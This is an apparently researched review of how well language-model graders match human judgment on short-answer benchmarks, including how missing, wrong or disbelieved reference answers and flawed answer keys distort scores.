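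A reply that no information is available can count as "not attempted" under SimpleQA Verified's revision and "incorrect" under KoSimpleQA's. This difference has a modest effect on the F-score. HCX SEED 14B scored 34.3% in its reasoning mode, with 34.0% of answers correct, 64.4% incorrect and 1.6% not attempted. If 10 of every 100 answers moved from "incorrect" to "not attempted", its score would rise to 36.1% without any more correct answers.

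### Extraction, swapping, voting and training

Some graders first extract the final answer from a long reply and then compare only that with the reference. Humanity's Last Exam, a set of very difficult academic questions, and BrowseComp, a test of finding obscure facts online, both use this approach. *QAEval* (2025) has one dataset for extracting short answers and another for training a scoring model. Its system has 0.6 billion parameters and a reported accuracy of 92.3%, higher than much larger general models such as GPT-4o.

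Extraction should help with the long answers that the 2023 graders misjudged. It also keeps the grader from penalizing an invented explanation around a correct answer, which may or may not be what the evaluator wants. If the extraction step picks out the wrong phrase, comparing that phrase correctly with the reference won't fix the error.

Another variant grades each answer twice, in case the order of the texts affects the score. RAGAS, a software library for evaluating question answering systems, does this in its "answer accuracy" measure, which Han and colleagues used in their comparison of 54 models. Two prompts present the question, candidate and reference in different orders. For each prompt, the grader gives 0 for no match, 2 for a partial match or 4 for an exact match. The program divides both scores by 4 and averages them, so a 4 and a 2 give (1 + 0.5) ÷ 2 = 0.75. Averaging reduces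 the effect of order, but if the grader is too strict in both orders, the average will still be too low.

Several different models can also vote, as in *Reference-Guided Verdict* (Badshah and Sajjad, 2025). Using three graders for every answer triples the number of calls. *DAFE* (Badshah and Sajjad, 2025), later published as *CLEV* (Badshah, Moustafa and Sajjad, 2025), reduces the number of calls by having two models grade every answer and a third grade it only if they disagree. The outcome is the same as a full vote, because a third vote can't overturn two that agree.

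*DAFE* used Llama 3.1 70B and the much smaller Mistral 7B as the first two graders, with GPT-3.5 Turbo as the tiebreaker. The first two disagreed on up to 20.3% of answers to TriviaQA questions and up to 44.3% on FreshQA, which includes questions about recent events. Even at the higher rate, the scheme averages 2.44 calls per answer, compared with 3 if all three models graded every answer. On Llama's answers to NQ-Open questions, it reached a kappa of 0.927 with the human majority, compared with 0.738 to 0.833 for five models each grading alone.

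Voting works best when the graders make different mistakes. If three graders each got 10% of answers wrong independently, the majority would be wrong on only 2.8%. Real graders often misgrade the same answers, and when the first two make the same mistake, the answer never reaches the tiebreaker. Badshah and Sajjad noticed that graders tended to accept wrong answers to time-sensitive questions, a likely source of such shared mistakes.

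Researchers can also train a model specifically to grade, as Bulian and colleagues did with BEM and others have done more recently with xVerify and CompassVerifier. *CompassVerifier* (2025) describes a family of models that check final answers, and VerifierBench, a test for such graders. The same models can supply the reward signal when developers train other models by reinforcement learning, which strengthens whatever behaviour earns a reward. Errors matter more in training than in evaluation, where accepting a wrong answer only slightly inflates one score. In training, the wrong answer is rewarded, and the model may learn to produce more like it.

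Benchmarks in the SimpleQA family have so far used general-purpose models as graders. KoSimpleQA used GPT-4o, SEALQA used GPT-4o mini, and SimpleQA Verified used the version of GPT-4.1 dated 14 April 2025, even for answers from the newer GPT-5. Using one dated version keeps scores comparable across systems. But if OpenAI withdraws that version, as it did with text-davinci-003, new systems will need a different grader, and someone will have to regrade the old answers before comparing old and new scores.

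## How closely graders match people on short answers

Short factual answers are the easiest case for a model grader because the reference is usually a name, a date or a number, and people seldom disagree about whether a candidate matches it. If graders couldn't match human judgment here, there would be little point in trying them on longer answers. Researchers have compared them with human graders many times since the 2023 study. In the best results, model graders now agree with people as well as two people agree with each other, although most of the comparisons are small and leave out awkward questions.

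### Trivia questions in 2024

Thakur and colleagues chose trivia because people agree about it, so they could attribute most disagreements to the grader. Their 13 graders were 11 language models and two word-matching rules. Each model received the question, the reference answers and the candidate answer, and had to reply with one word, "correct" or "incorrect".

The study measured agreement with Scott's pi, which differs from kappa only in the chance level, p_e. Kappa uses the grader's acceptance rate and the people's acceptance rate separately, while pi uses their average, m, for both:

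p_e = m² + (1 − m)²

Pi and kappa are equal when the grader and the people accept the same share of answers. Otherwise pi is lower, usually only slightly. For the fire-safety grader, m is (0.621 + 0.720) ÷ 2 = 0.671 and p_e is 0.558, so pi is 0.735, compared with a kappa of 0.738.

On the trivia answers, the best graders were two 70-billion-parameter Llama models from Meta, both at 0.88, and GPT-4 Turbo at 0.87. People reached 0.96. Older and smaller models did worse, with Llama 2 70B at 0.69 and Mistral 7B at 0.66.

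Percent agreement made these differences hard to see. Llama 3 8B agreed with people on well over 80% of answers, but its pi was only 0.59. Some graders with more than 90% average agreement still missed the human score by over ten points on some systems. A score can't be off by more than the share of answers on which the grader and people disagree, so these graders must have agreed with people less often than their average on those systems. High average agreement is therefore only weak evidence that a grader will score the next system accurately. Graders with a pi above 0.80 stayed within about five points of the human score.

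Some graders also failed tests that a person would easily pass. When Thakur and colleagues replaced every answer with "Yes" or "Sure", Llama 2 70B accepted many of these answers as correct. The researchers suspect that when an answer is unrelated to the question, the grader may judge the reference answer instead. Several models also sometimes rejected answers that repeated a reference answer word for word.

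### Matching compared with multiple choice

A year later, Chandak and colleagues reported much closer agreement. They wanted to know whether model grading could replace multiple choice, which many benchmarks use because it needs no grader. With multiple choice, however, a system may pick the right option without being able to produce the answer. They trained a small model to choose among the options without seeing the question, and it scored 41% on MMLU-Pro, where guessing among the ten options would score 10%. *Reasoning Models Are Test Exploiters* tested 27 models on 15 benchmarks and found that models trained for reasoning are especially good at using the options.

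The first comparison used hard MATH problems and included multiple choice as well as model grading. Qwen2.5-7B, a small model from Alibaba, answered the problems, and the table shows how well each method agreed with the rule-based checker.

| Method | Scott's pi |
|---|---|
| DeepSeek-V3 with the reference answer | 0.98 |
| Qwen3 1.7B with the reference answer | 0.97 |
| DeepSeek-V3 without the reference answer | 0.72 |
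| Multiple choice, each option judged true or false | 0.43 |
| Ordinary multiple choice | 0.26 |
| Multiple choice, most probable option | 0.07 |

Ordinary multiple choice overestimated the model's accuracy, and 85% of the method's errors were false accepts. In the true-or-false version, the model got credit only if it accepted the right option and rejected all the others. This put its accuracy at about 50%, close to the 52% from matching, but the method's pi was only 0.43 because it was often wrong about which problems the model could solve.

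The comparison is a little unfair to multiple choice, because the graders marked the same answers as the checker did, while each multiple-choice method required a new attempt at the problem. Even a perfectly graded second free-form attempt would not have agreed completely with the first. But this difference can hardly explain the gap between 0.26 and 0.97.

A program can already check most mathematics, so the second comparison used MMLU-Pro, which covers many academic subjects, and GPQA-Diamond, a set of 198 very difficult science questions. Four models answered the questions without seeing the options, and the correct option served as the reference. Two authors independently graded 800 answers from MMLU-Pro and 792 from GPQA-Diamond. They could search the web and use calculators, and spent about a minute on each MMLU-Pro answer.

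On both sets, the two human graders agreed with each other most closely. Larger recent models, such as DeepSeek-V3 and Llama 4 Scout, agreed with the humans about as well as the humans agreed with each other, and the small Qwen3 4B came close. Graders without the reference did worse, and multiple choice did worst. For the strongest grader without the reference, more than 80% of the errors were wrong answers marked correct.

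These results come from questions selected to work without their multiple-choice options. Many questions make no sense without the options ("Which of the following is correct?"), and others have several right answers. DeepSeek-V3 cut MMLU-Pro from 12,000 questions to about 5,500, and the researchers drew 800 of those. They then kept only the questions that both annotators considered specific enough and limited to one correct answer, which left 493 from MMLU-Pro and 126 from GPQA-Diamond. The filtering removed many law, psychology and history questions, so the evidence comes disproportionately from science and engineering.

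Switching from multiple choice to matching also changed the rankings. On MMLU-Pro, Gemma 3 27B and a version of Llama 70B trained on the outputs of DeepSeek's R1 fell considerably. On GPQA-Diamond, WizardLM 2 and Llama 4 Scout dropped, while small commercial models such as GPT-4.1 Nano and Claude 3.5 Haiku rose. Accuracy on GPQA-Diamond fell by more than 20% across the models. Changing the grader had much less effect, as the rankings differed only slightly between DeepSeek-V3, Llama 4 Scout and Qwen3 4B as graders, and none of the differences was statistically significant.

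Free-form answers graded by Llama 4 Scout also cost less in total than multiple choice, because models wrote longer responses when they saw options. They often solved the problem first, then tried again if their answer wasn't among the options.

Chandak and colleagues argue that this became possible only with recent models. The questions and the answering systems also changed between the trivia study and theirs, so comparing the two doesn't isolate the effect of newer graders. But the improvement is large, and the graders they tested are now old.

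### Reading comprehension and company documents

In *LLM-as-a-Judge* (2025), Ho, Boudin and colleagues tested graders on four datasets whose answers come from a supplied passage. The grader saw the passage, the question, the reference answer and the candidate answer. Two of the authors graded eight models' answers to a sample of questions, with one person per question, giving 1,288 human verdicts.

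The best grader, Qwen 2.5 72B, had an average correlation of 0.85 with the human verdicts, compared with 0.40 for token F1 and 0.22 for exact match. Llama 3.3 70B averaged 0.75 and Mistral 7B averaged 0.65. Qwen's correlation ranged from 0.72 to 0.95 depending on which model wrote the answers. For yes-or-no verdicts, this correlation equals kappa if the grader and people accept the same share of answers, and is somewhat higher than kappa if they don't.

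The choice of grader could change a score a great deal. Mixtral 8x7B scored 0.1% by exact match on DROP, a dataset of questions that need arithmetic or counting, because it almost never replied with just the number. When a model graded the answers that had failed exact match, the score rose to 60.6% with Qwen as the grader and 72.4% with Llama. Exact match was clearly wrong, but the two model graders still differed by about 12 points, and human grades favoured Qwen's score.

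*Judge's Verdict*, the comparison of 54 graders by Han and colleagues, used longer and messier material. Its six sources included technical support questions, earnings reports and other company documents. The annotators had relevant expertise and had to reach 80% accuracy in a pilot before continuing.

The first test required a correlation of at least 0.80 with the average human score, and 36 models passed. Correlation alone is a weak test because a grader that scored every answer 0.3 points lower than people did would still have a perfect correlation. Nine of the 36 then failed a second test, which compared their kappa with the annotators to the annotators' kappa with each other. The top model, Mixtral 8x22B, averaged 0.813 with the annotators, who averaged 0.801 among themselves. Han and colleagues call it and three others "super-consistent" and discuss whether such models identify the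 right answer more reliably than people or miss subtleties. The 0.012 difference between the model's kappa and the annotators' is too small to support either explanation.

Newer models were not always better graders. GPT-5's chat version reached 0.720 and GPT-4o 0.728, both below the older Mixtral 8x22B. Han and colleagues conclude that size alone does not explain the differences. Evaluators therefore have to check whether a stronger model agrees more closely with people.

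### The small checks of 2026

Many researchers now use a model grader in studies of something else and add a short comparison with people. One of the best results comes from *When Do Supervised UQ Ensembles Improve LLM Hallucination Detection?* (2026), which studies methods for detecting false answers. Two people compared 400 short answers from five datasets with the references. The grader, Gemini 2.5 Flash, had a kappa of 0.97 with one person and 0.93 with the other, compared with 0.95 between the two people.

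The sample contained equal numbers of answers that the grader had accepted and rejected. That is a sensible way to find both kinds of error, but it also raises kappa. If a grader is wrong about 2% of the answers it accepts and 2% of those it rejects, it agrees with people 98% of the time on both a balanced sample and a test where it accepts 90% of answers. But its kappa is 0.96 on the balanced sample and 0.90 on the test.

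Results for single datasets depend on very few disagreements. Each dataset had 80 answers, so each disagreement lowers kappa by about 0.025. On HotpotQA, whose questions require facts from more than one article, the two people had a kappa of 0.85, which means they disagreed on about six answers. The grader and the first annotator had a kappa of 0.97, or about one disagreement. The researchers infer that ambiguous references, not grader errors, caused the disagreements. That may be right, but the pattern could also mean that the first annotator happened to read the references as literally as the grader did.

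*KMMMU* (2026), a set of Korean questions with images, covering many subjects, used the same grader and compared it with people on 600 answers, 100 from each of six model runs. Agreement ranged from 88% to 98%. An observed 88% on 100 answers is compatible with a true rate of about 80% to 93%. The sample also included multiple-choice answers, which are easier to match than free-form ones. Where the grader agreed less with people, the people also tended to agree less with each other, which suggests that some answers were hard to interpret.

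### People and graders with the same reference

In most of these studies, people and the model grader both compared the candidate answer with the same reference answer. Han and colleagues describe the two tasks as identical. High agreement therefore shows that the model compares texts as people do, but it is much weaker evidence of whether either would detect a wrong reference or a false statement added to a correct answer.

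One MMLU-Pro question asks for the total change in entropy when nitrogen gas doubles its volume in a reversible expansion at constant temperature. The reference is 0, because the surroundings lose as much entropy as the gas gains. Gemma 3 27B calculated the change for the gas alone and answered 2.89 joules per kelvin. Anyone can mark this wrong by comparing the two numbers, without knowing any physics. If the reference had mistakenly been 2.89, the grader and a person relying on the reference would both have accepted the answer, and their agreement would have been just as high.

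Chandak and colleagues let their annotators look things up, but acknowledge that on such specialised questions a person can only grade by comparing the answer with the reference. The people and the model also followed nearly the same rules. Both allowed numbers to differ by up to 1% and accepted answers that contained everything in the reference and more. The model's prompt also included the line "You DO NOT NEED to assess the correctness of the response." If the reference were "Mary Shelley", the answer "Mary Shelley, who first published it in 1823" should therefore pass with both, and the wrong date would never appear as a disagreement.

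Researchers can also remove questions with wrong reference answers before measuring agreement. Ho and colleagues sampled 200 questions, removed 39 that had incorrect reference answers, and calculated the correlation of 0.85 on the other 161. This was reasonable for testing how well the grader matches answers, but the grader's benchmark scores include such questions, which make up nearly a fifth of the total if the sample is typical.

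The 2023 study was a harder test because it asked people whether answers were true. Part of the apparent progress since then may come from giving people and graders the same task. That change can't explain all of it, because Thakur and colleagues' annotators also graded against references, and in 2024 the best models were still well behind them.

### Where agreement drops

The gap between graders and people varies by task. The figures below are kappas, except for trivia, where they are Scott's pi.

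| Task | People with each other | Grader with people |
|---|---|---|
| Five short-answer datasets (2026) | 0.95 | 0.93 and 0.97 |
| Six sources, with half marks (2025) | 0.80 | 0.81 (best of 54 models) |
| Trivia (2024) | 0.96 | 0.88 (best of 11 models) |
| South Korean fire-safety law (2026) | 0.88 | 0.74 |
| Brazilian university entrance exam (2026) | 0.82 | 0.64 and 0.69 |

Model graders often misjudge **partial answers**, even in trivia. One question asked for the five Tudor monarchs other than Lady Jane Grey. "Henry VII, Henry VIII, Edward, Mary, and Elizabeth" was wrong under the human guidelines because it didn't specify which Edward, Mary and Elizabeth. GPT-4 Turbo rejected only 34% of such underspecified answers, and Llama 3 70B only 23%. They rejected 98% and 97% of answers that named the wrong person or thing. In Chae and colleagues' fire-safety study, by contrast, the grader rejected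 some underspecified answers that people accepted. Graders can therefore be either too lenient or too strict about missing detail. The evaluator has to decide how much detail is enough, and the grader may apply a different standard unless the instructions are explicit.

**Answers with several parts** give a grader more chances to be wrong. *BLUEX v2* (2026) consists of open-ended questions from Brazilian university entrance exams, each with a list of criteria for a good answer. Two people and a model, Sabiá, marked 55 answers on a total of 200 criteria, an average of 3.6 per answer. The model agreed with one person on 89.5% of the criteria and with the other on 87.0%, while the two people agreed with each other on 94.5%. If disagreements were independent, the model and a person would agree on every criterion for only about 63% of answers, compared with 81% for two people. Disagreements probably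 cluster in the same answers, so the real figures would be higher, but the gap would remain.

Most of Sabiá's errors were false accepts. Only wrong answers can be falsely accepted, so a lenient grader gives the most extra credit to the weakest systems. This narrows the gaps between them and the best systems, making them harder to rank. *BLUEX v2* describes false accepts as a preferable kind of error in a benchmark meant for ranking, which is doubtful for this reason.

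**Hedged answers and refusals** have rarely been tested separately. In the trivia study, a small category of wrong answers included replies such as "I'm sorry but I do not know the answer to that question". GPT-4 Turbo marked only 20% of this category as incorrect and Llama 3 70B 40%, though these percentages are based on about a dozen answers at most. KoSimpleQA reduced a similar weakness by adding examples to the prompt. Both results concern replies that don't commit to an answer. A hedged but correct answer, such as "I think it was Mary Shelley", may be much easier to grade, but none of these studies tested this separately.

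Specialist fields tend to show lower agreement. *LLM-as-a-Judge in Healthcare* (2026), a review, found a median kappa of 0.78 between models and human experts in the ten studies that reported one, though it covers many kinds of healthcare task, not just matching short answers. In one of its examples, Claude Opus 4.6 had a kappa of 0.78 with people when it checked medical concepts, but only 0.24 when researchers had altered the concepts. A grader tested only on ordinary answers might therefore look reliable but miss deliberately introduced errors.

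Even within general reading comprehension, how well graders do depends on the kind of answer. Ho and colleagues found that graders did best on numbers and dates and worse on questions about a person's job. Jobs are probably harder because they can be described in many overlapping ways. People could disagree about whether "filmmaker" matches "screenwriter and director", whereas 1949 and 1950 are clearly different answers.

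**Less common languages** do not show a consistent drop in agreement. The Korean results for *KMMMU* are close to those for English, while the kappas for the Portuguese exam and the Urdu constitution questions are lower. But the Portuguese exam asked for longer answers, and the Urdu kappa was low partly because people had accepted nearly every answer. To isolate the effect of language, researchers would need people and models to grade the same answers in two languages.

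*The Linguistic Knowledge Benchmark* (2026) tests knowledge of the basics of early reading and writing in English and Kiswahili, using three models to grade the short answers. Each pair of models agreed on 97.5% to 98.7% of the Kiswahili answers, with kappas of 0.944 to 0.970. In English, agreement was 92.8% to 96.4%, with kappas of 0.773 to 0.897. The Kiswahili results are mildly reassuring, because graders that made random errors in the language would have disagreed more often. But these figures compare the models only with each other, not with people, and three models with the same gap in their knowledge of Kiswahili would also agree.

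## What happens when the reference is missing, wrong or disbelieved

Model graders match people closely on short answers when they have a correct reference. Many evaluations have no references, because experts are expensive. Others have wrong references, and even a correct reference may contradict the answer the grading model would have given. In these cases, the grader's own knowledge affects its grades.

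### Grading without a reference

Krumdick, Lovering and colleagues (2025), in *No Free Labels*, measured how much worse a grader performs without a reference. Financial analysts wrote 160 business and finance questions with worked answers, spending about an hour on each. One question is how a two-year telephone lease that starts on April 1, with payments of $3,000, $9,000 and $9,000, affects the accounts for that calendar year. In the reference answer, the $21,000 is spread evenly over the two years, so the expense for the nine months from April to December is $7,875.

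The researchers added 40 mathematics and reasoning questions from MT-Bench, a benchmark for chat models. Six models answered all 200 questions, giving 1,200 responses, and each response received three human annotations of "correct", "incorrect" or "not sure". The annotators had the human-written reference and marked a response incorrect if any part was wrong.

Five of the six models then graded the responses with no reference, with their own answer as the reference, or with the human reference. The table gives their kappas with the human verdicts, separately for questions the grader had answered correctly and questions it had got wrong.

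| Grader | Its own answer was | No reference | Own answer as reference | Human reference |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | right | 0.46 | 0.52 | 0.59 |
| | wrong | 0.16 | 0.13 | 0.81 |
| Llama 3.3 70B | right | 0.61 | 0.54 | 0.73 |
| | wrong | 0.13 | 0.23 | 0.69 |
| Phi-4 | right | 0.48 | 0.47 | 0.67 |
| | wrong | 0.03 | 0.02 | 0.56 |
| Qwen 2.5 7B | right | 0.31 | 0.37 | 0.54 |
| | wrong | 0.08 | 0.21 | 0.56 |
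| Yi 1.5 34B | right | 0.23 | 0.29 | 0.43 |
| | wrong | 0.18 | 0.14 | 0.65 |

On questions that GPT-4o could not answer, its verdicts without a reference were little better than chance. Writing out its own answer first did not help, presumably because that answer was wrong. Giving it the human reference raised its kappa to 0.81. The margins of error are wide (about ±0.14 for kappa in each of these three conditions), but all five graders showed the same pattern. The pattern also appeared when the graders had to pick the correct response from a pair. In that task, GPT-4o's kappa on questions it had failed was 0.30 without a reference and 0.83 with the human one.

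Kappa depends on the batch of answers, so the figures are easier to compare along a row than between rows. GPT-4o's kappas of 0.81 and 0.59 with the human reference therefore don't show that it grades better when it doesn't know the answer. A safer conclusion is that a small model with a correct reference can beat a much larger one without it, as Qwen 2.5 7B did against GPT-4o.

These results cover only the clearer cases. Krumdick and colleagues excluded the 14% of responses on which the annotators either reached no consensus or agreed that they were not sure. This removed about 16% of the finance responses and 5% of those from MT-Bench. A grader in actual use has to judge such responses too, and the results don't show how well these graders would have done on them.

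All the study's graders date from 2024, even in its April 2026 revision. Newer models can answer more of these questions, so they would fail this way less often. But evaluators usually care most about questions the best models still get wrong, and a grader of similar ability will get many of them wrong too.

### Self-preference

Krumdick and colleagues also found that models, on average, accepted wrong answers more often when the answers were their own than when they came from other models. The difference was largest when the grader had no reference or had written the reference itself. A human reference reduced this difference and lowered both false accepts and false rejects overall.

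Part of this effect, usually called self-preference, probably comes from gaps in the grader's knowledge rather than favouritism. A model grading its own wrong answer is grading a question it failed, but it may well be able to answer a question that another model got wrong.

Two later studies found no such bias. *The Linguistic Knowledge Benchmark* counted how often each of three recent graders accepted an answer that the other two rejected, and found that the graders were not meaningfully more lenient towards models from their own provider. *Grading Needs a Rubric, Not Intelligence* (2026) studied exam answers and found no bias towards the grader's own model family as long as the grader had a rubric, a list of criteria for a good answer. Without the rubric, scores rose and the graders agreed less with one another. Nearly all of the rubric's benefit came from its official answer.

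### Too generous or too strict

Graders without a reference usually err by accepting wrong answers. In *LLM Judges Can Be Too Generous When There Is No Reference Answer*, Chalamalasetti and Vajjala (2026) found that graders tended to do this in all three languages they tested. Adding the reference to the prompt reversed as many as 85% of the verdicts in some settings, and on a subset with human annotations, the changes generally brought the graders into closer agreement with people. Most errors by Chandak and colleagues' strongest grader without a reference were also false accepts.

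A grader without a reference can also reject correct answers. *Reliability of Language-Model Judges for Quantitative Scientific Question Answering* (2026) used questions about perovskite solar cells that asked for statistics from a particular body of data. Without a reference, Claude Opus had a kappa of 0.557 and rejected 30.7% of the correct answers because it had no way to verify the figures. A plausible explanation for both results is that a model tends to accept a fluent statement that sounds right and to doubt a precise number it can't confirm. An evaluator without references therefore can't assume the scores are too high. Chalamalasetti and Vajjala recommend first checking the grader on a sample that does have references.

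A source passage can replace some of what a reference provides. *The Anatomy of a Blind Spot* (2026) tested this on question answering. A grader with neither passage nor reference had a balanced accuracy (the average of its accuracy on right answers and on wrong ones) of 0.645, where chance is 0.5. With the passage it reached 0.852, and with the reference 0.919. The score with the reference is somewhat inflated, because the correct answers in this test repeated the reference. On summaries, where many different texts are acceptable, a grader with only a reference did no better than one with neither, and the reference led it to flag correct sentences as wrong.

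### When the reference is wrong

The graders in *No Free Labels* did better with a human reference. To test whether this was because a person had written it or because it was correct, Krumdick and colleagues tried other references on the questions that GPT-4o had answered correctly. Some were GPT-4o's own answers, which people had verified. Others were references for different questions, or human references that people had edited to contain a mistake that changed the final answer.

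| Reference | Kappa with people, all five graders |
|---|---|
| Written by people | 0.69 |
| Written by GPT-4o and verified by people | 0.61 |
| From another question | 0.50 |
| None | 0.46 |
| Deliberately wrong | 0.21 |

Whether the reference was correct mattered most. Verified model answers worked nearly as well as human-written references, and the margins of error overlap. Krumdick and colleagues conclude that people can verify a model's answers instead of writing their own, but warn that a grader may then favour the model that wrote them. A reference from another question did no harm overall, presumably because the graders ignored it. A slightly wrong reference was much worse than none, because it made the graders reject correct answers.

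A grader that followed a wrong reference perfectly would reject almost every answer, and its kappa with people who know the truth would be about 0, so the 0.21 is not simply a sign of bad grading. The graders scored above 0 because they did not always follow the reference. Most of these departures were mistakes, such as stating that the response agreed with the reference when it did not, but in some cases a grader recognised that the reference was wrong and accepted the correct response.

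### How common wrong references are

References written by models can be very unreliable. GPT-4 wrote MT-Bench's reference answers for mathematics and reasoning questions, and Krumdick and colleagues found that 15 of the 40 had a wrong final answer or invalid reasoning.

References from people contain errors too. MMLU is a widely used set of multiple-choice questions on academic subjects, and *Are We Done with MMLU?* (2024) estimated that 6.49% of its questions contain an error. Some of these lack necessary context, and others have the wrong option recorded as correct, sometimes only because a program misread the original source. Error rates can be higher in specialised fields. The Decoder's *Nearly 29 percent of "Humanity's Last Exam" chemistry/biology answers are wrong* reports an estimate by the research organisation FutureHouse that about 29% of that test's biology and chemistry questions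 have wrong or misleading answers. The test's own expert reviewers had spent only a few minutes on each question.

Wrong reference answers are also concentrated among the questions that look hardest, because a model that answers such a question correctly is marked wrong. For SimpleQA Verified, Haas and colleagues cut the original set to 1,218 questions, favouring those that three leading models had all got wrong. They then compared the references with web sources and the answers of models that could search. They removed 145 questions (12%) for ambiguity or conflicting sources and corrected other references where they could. SimpleQA had estimated that about 3% of the questions in the whole set were flawed. The removals and corrections raised Gemini 2.5 Pro's F-score from 54.0% to 56.5%, before the researchers added acceptable ranges for numbers.

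Medical questions show the same concentration. *From Small to Large* (2026) reports that twelve models all missed 107 questions across several medical benchmarks. On 94 of these, at least eight models chose the same answer. Claude Opus 5.5 judged the key wrong, outdated or ambiguous for 65 of the 107 (61%), compared with 13% of the questions on which the four leading models disagreed with each other. However, Claude may make the same mistakes as the twelve models.

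Yue and Vance, of the University of Colorado Boulder, had human experts check a similar set of disputed keys. According to EconoTimes' *Preprint Finds 63 Incorrect MMLU Answer Keys Among 69 Disputed Questions* (2026), they gave 5,406 MMLU questions to twelve models, four each from Anthropic, Google and OpenAI. On 69 questions, all twelve models chose the same option and the key gave a different one. The key was wrong on 63 of these, and the other six are unresolved. The models' shared answer was right on 61 of the 63. Of the remaining two, one had no fully correct option, and the experts chose a different option from the models on the other.

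One question was what happens to US net exports and gross domestic product (GDP) when someone imports a Chinese-made entertainment system. In the answer key, both fall. The models answered that net exports fall and GDP stays the same. They were right, because the purchase adds as much to domestic spending as the import subtracts from net exports.

### Why the strongest systems lose most

Suppose a share *e* of the references is wrong, and a system's true accuracy is *a* on every kind of question. Let *m* be the share of the faulty questions on which the system happens to give the wrong reference answer. If the grader follows the references, the system's measured score is

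(1 − e) × a + e × m

so it loses e × (a − m). A strong system has a high *a* and a low *m*, so it loses the most.

On a four-option multiple-choice test where 5% of the answer keys are wrong, a system that is right 98% of the time loses about 4.9 points, because it almost never picks the option wrongly marked correct. A system that is right 40% of the time picks each wrong option about 20% of the time, so it loses only 0.05 × (0.40 − 0.20), or one point. The wrong keys therefore shrink the measured gap between the two systems. They also make the strong system's recorded mistakes misleading, since about 70% of them are really correct answers, compared with about 3% for the weak system.

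If *m* is larger than *a*, the system gains from the wrong keys. This can happen when a model has seen the test during training and memorised the answers along with their errors.

When the lost points are spread evenly across systems, the gaps between scores shrink but the ranking stays the same. But the best systems are often only a point or two apart, so a few bad questions can decide their order. Stanford AI Lab reports that on GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems with 88 flawed questions, DeepSeek-R1 ranked third from the bottom at first and second from the top after researchers revised the test. Wrong keys were only part of the cause. Truong's *Fantastic Bugs and Where to Find Them in AI Benchmarks* also lists ambiguous questions and faulty grading, such as rejecting "4.00" when the key is "4".

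### When the grader disbelieves the reference

A reference that is wrong, or newer than the grader's training data, may contradict the answer the grader would have given. Lee, Hwang and colleagues (2026), in *Judging Against the Reference*, created such conflicts by replacing the references for questions from NQ-Open, PopQA, FreshQA and SciQ (a set of science questions) with wrong ones. Each wrong reference was either an answer of the same type from elsewhere in the dataset (a random swap) or a believable answer written by GPT-5 (a plausible swap).

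GPT-4o wrote one candidate answer to match each reference, so every question gave four pairings. For the question "Who is Mowgli's main enemy in *The Jungle Book*?", the random swap replaced the tiger Shere Khan with Bing Russell, an American actor:

| Reference | Candidate answer | Verdict that follows the reference |
|---|---|---|
| Shere Khan | Shere Khan | Correct |
| Shere Khan | Bing Russell | Incorrect |
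| Bing Russell | Shere Khan | Incorrect |
| Bing Russell | Bing Russell | Correct |

A grader's accuracy with the original references is the average of its accuracies on the top two pairings, and its accuracy with the swapped references is the average for the bottom two. The accuracy gap is

gap = accuracy with original references − accuracy with swapped references

A grader that always follows the reference has a gap of zero, and one that rejects everything is 50% accurate in both conditions. Lee and colleagues tested 13 graders with the SimpleQA prompt. The table gives the percentage accuracy of five of them on SciQ.

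| Grader | Original | Random swap | Original | Plausible swap |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 98.5 | 49.8 | 99.1 | 77.1 |
| GPT-5 | 97.6 | 95.3 | 99.4 | 98.1 |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 96.0 | 36.2 | 92.0 | 78.8 |
| Qwen3 30B | 98.6 | 49.3 | 91.7 | 72.6 |
| Qwen3 30B, reasoning version | 99.0 | 85.2 | 99.2 | 95.7 |

(There are two columns for the original references because the non-matching candidate depends on the kind of swap.)

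The gaps were largest on SciQ, probably because models know basic science well. With random swaps, GPT-4o's gap was 48.7 points on SciQ and 27.1 on PopQA. Random swaps also produced larger gaps than plausible swaps did, but real mistakes in references are more often plausible. The largest gaps are therefore bigger than those that ordinary wrong references would produce.

Lee and colleagues attribute the failures to the graders' own knowledge, and three other results support this explanation. The gap almost disappeared when they chose wrong references that matched the grader's own answer, so the graders were able to follow a wrong reference. The gap was larger when the new reference was a famous person than when it was an obscure one. It was small for facts that change quickly, about which a model is likely to have weaker expectations.

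In effect, GPT-4o required an answer to be both true and in agreement with the reference, and hardly any answer can be both when the reference is wrong. With random swaps on SciQ, it accepted only 14.0% of the candidates that matched the swapped reference and rejected 85.5% of the true answers because they did not match. It was not grading by the truth instead, since its accuracy by that standard would be (14.5 + 86.0) ÷ 2, or about 50%, which is no better than its score for following the reference. Llama 3.3 70B came closer to overruling the reference and accepted 58% of the true answers.

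### What prompting changed

Lee and colleagues tried four other prompts with GPT-4o. One told it to rely only on the reference, and another included examples with swapped references. A third asked for reasoning before the verdict, and the last took a majority vote over several such attempts. These are the accuracy gaps in percentage points:

| Prompt | SciQ, random | SciQ, plausible | PopQA, random | PopQA, plausible |
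|---|---|---|---|---|
| Standard | 48.7 | 22.0 | 27.1 | 10.9 |
| Rely only on the reference | 34.1 | 20.2 | 18.5 | 10.4 |
| Examples | 49.2 | 26.6 | 25.9 | 12.4 |
| Reasoning first | 66.2 | 17.8 | 15.7 | 2.3 |
| Reasoning and voting | 65.4 | 11.8 | 16.7 | 2.0 |

The direct instruction helped on every dataset but left a large gap. Reasoning reduced the gap for plausible swaps but made it much larger for random swaps on SciQ. The researchers read 50 cases in which reasoning had turned a right verdict into a wrong one. In all of them, the model had used its own knowledge to contradict the reference. In the Mowgli example, it called the reference incorrect, gave Shere Khan as the right answer and rejected the candidate.

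### Does the problem persist in more capable graders?

Lee and colleagues say that the problem persists as models become more capable, and their evidence supports this well for model size. With random swaps on SciQ, the gap was 42.3 points for Qwen 2.5 with 7 billion parameters, 49.3 with 32 billion and 57.6 with 72 billion. Larger models know more, so their knowledge probably conflicts with the reference more often.

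But size is only one part of capability, and the claim fits the rest of their figures poorly. GPT-5's gap on the same test was 2.3 points, and it was below 3 on all four datasets with either kind of swap. Reasoning training cut the gap for Qwen3 30B from 49.3 points to 13.8, but for Qwen3 4B only from 44.3 to 40.0. GPT-5's results show that a general-purpose model can nearly always follow references it would disagree with, without special training as a grader.

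Findings about language models often weaken like this. *The Shelf Life of LLM findings* (Turner, 2026) describes a Stanford study that retested 50 widely cited findings on 20 models. Within 15 months of publication, most had weakened considerably or no longer held. The failure on swapped references still matters to anyone who uses an older or smaller grader to save money, and many benchmarks specify such a grader. GPT-4o and GPT-4.1 are both common choices, and GPT-4.1's gap for random swaps on SciQ was 41.1 points.

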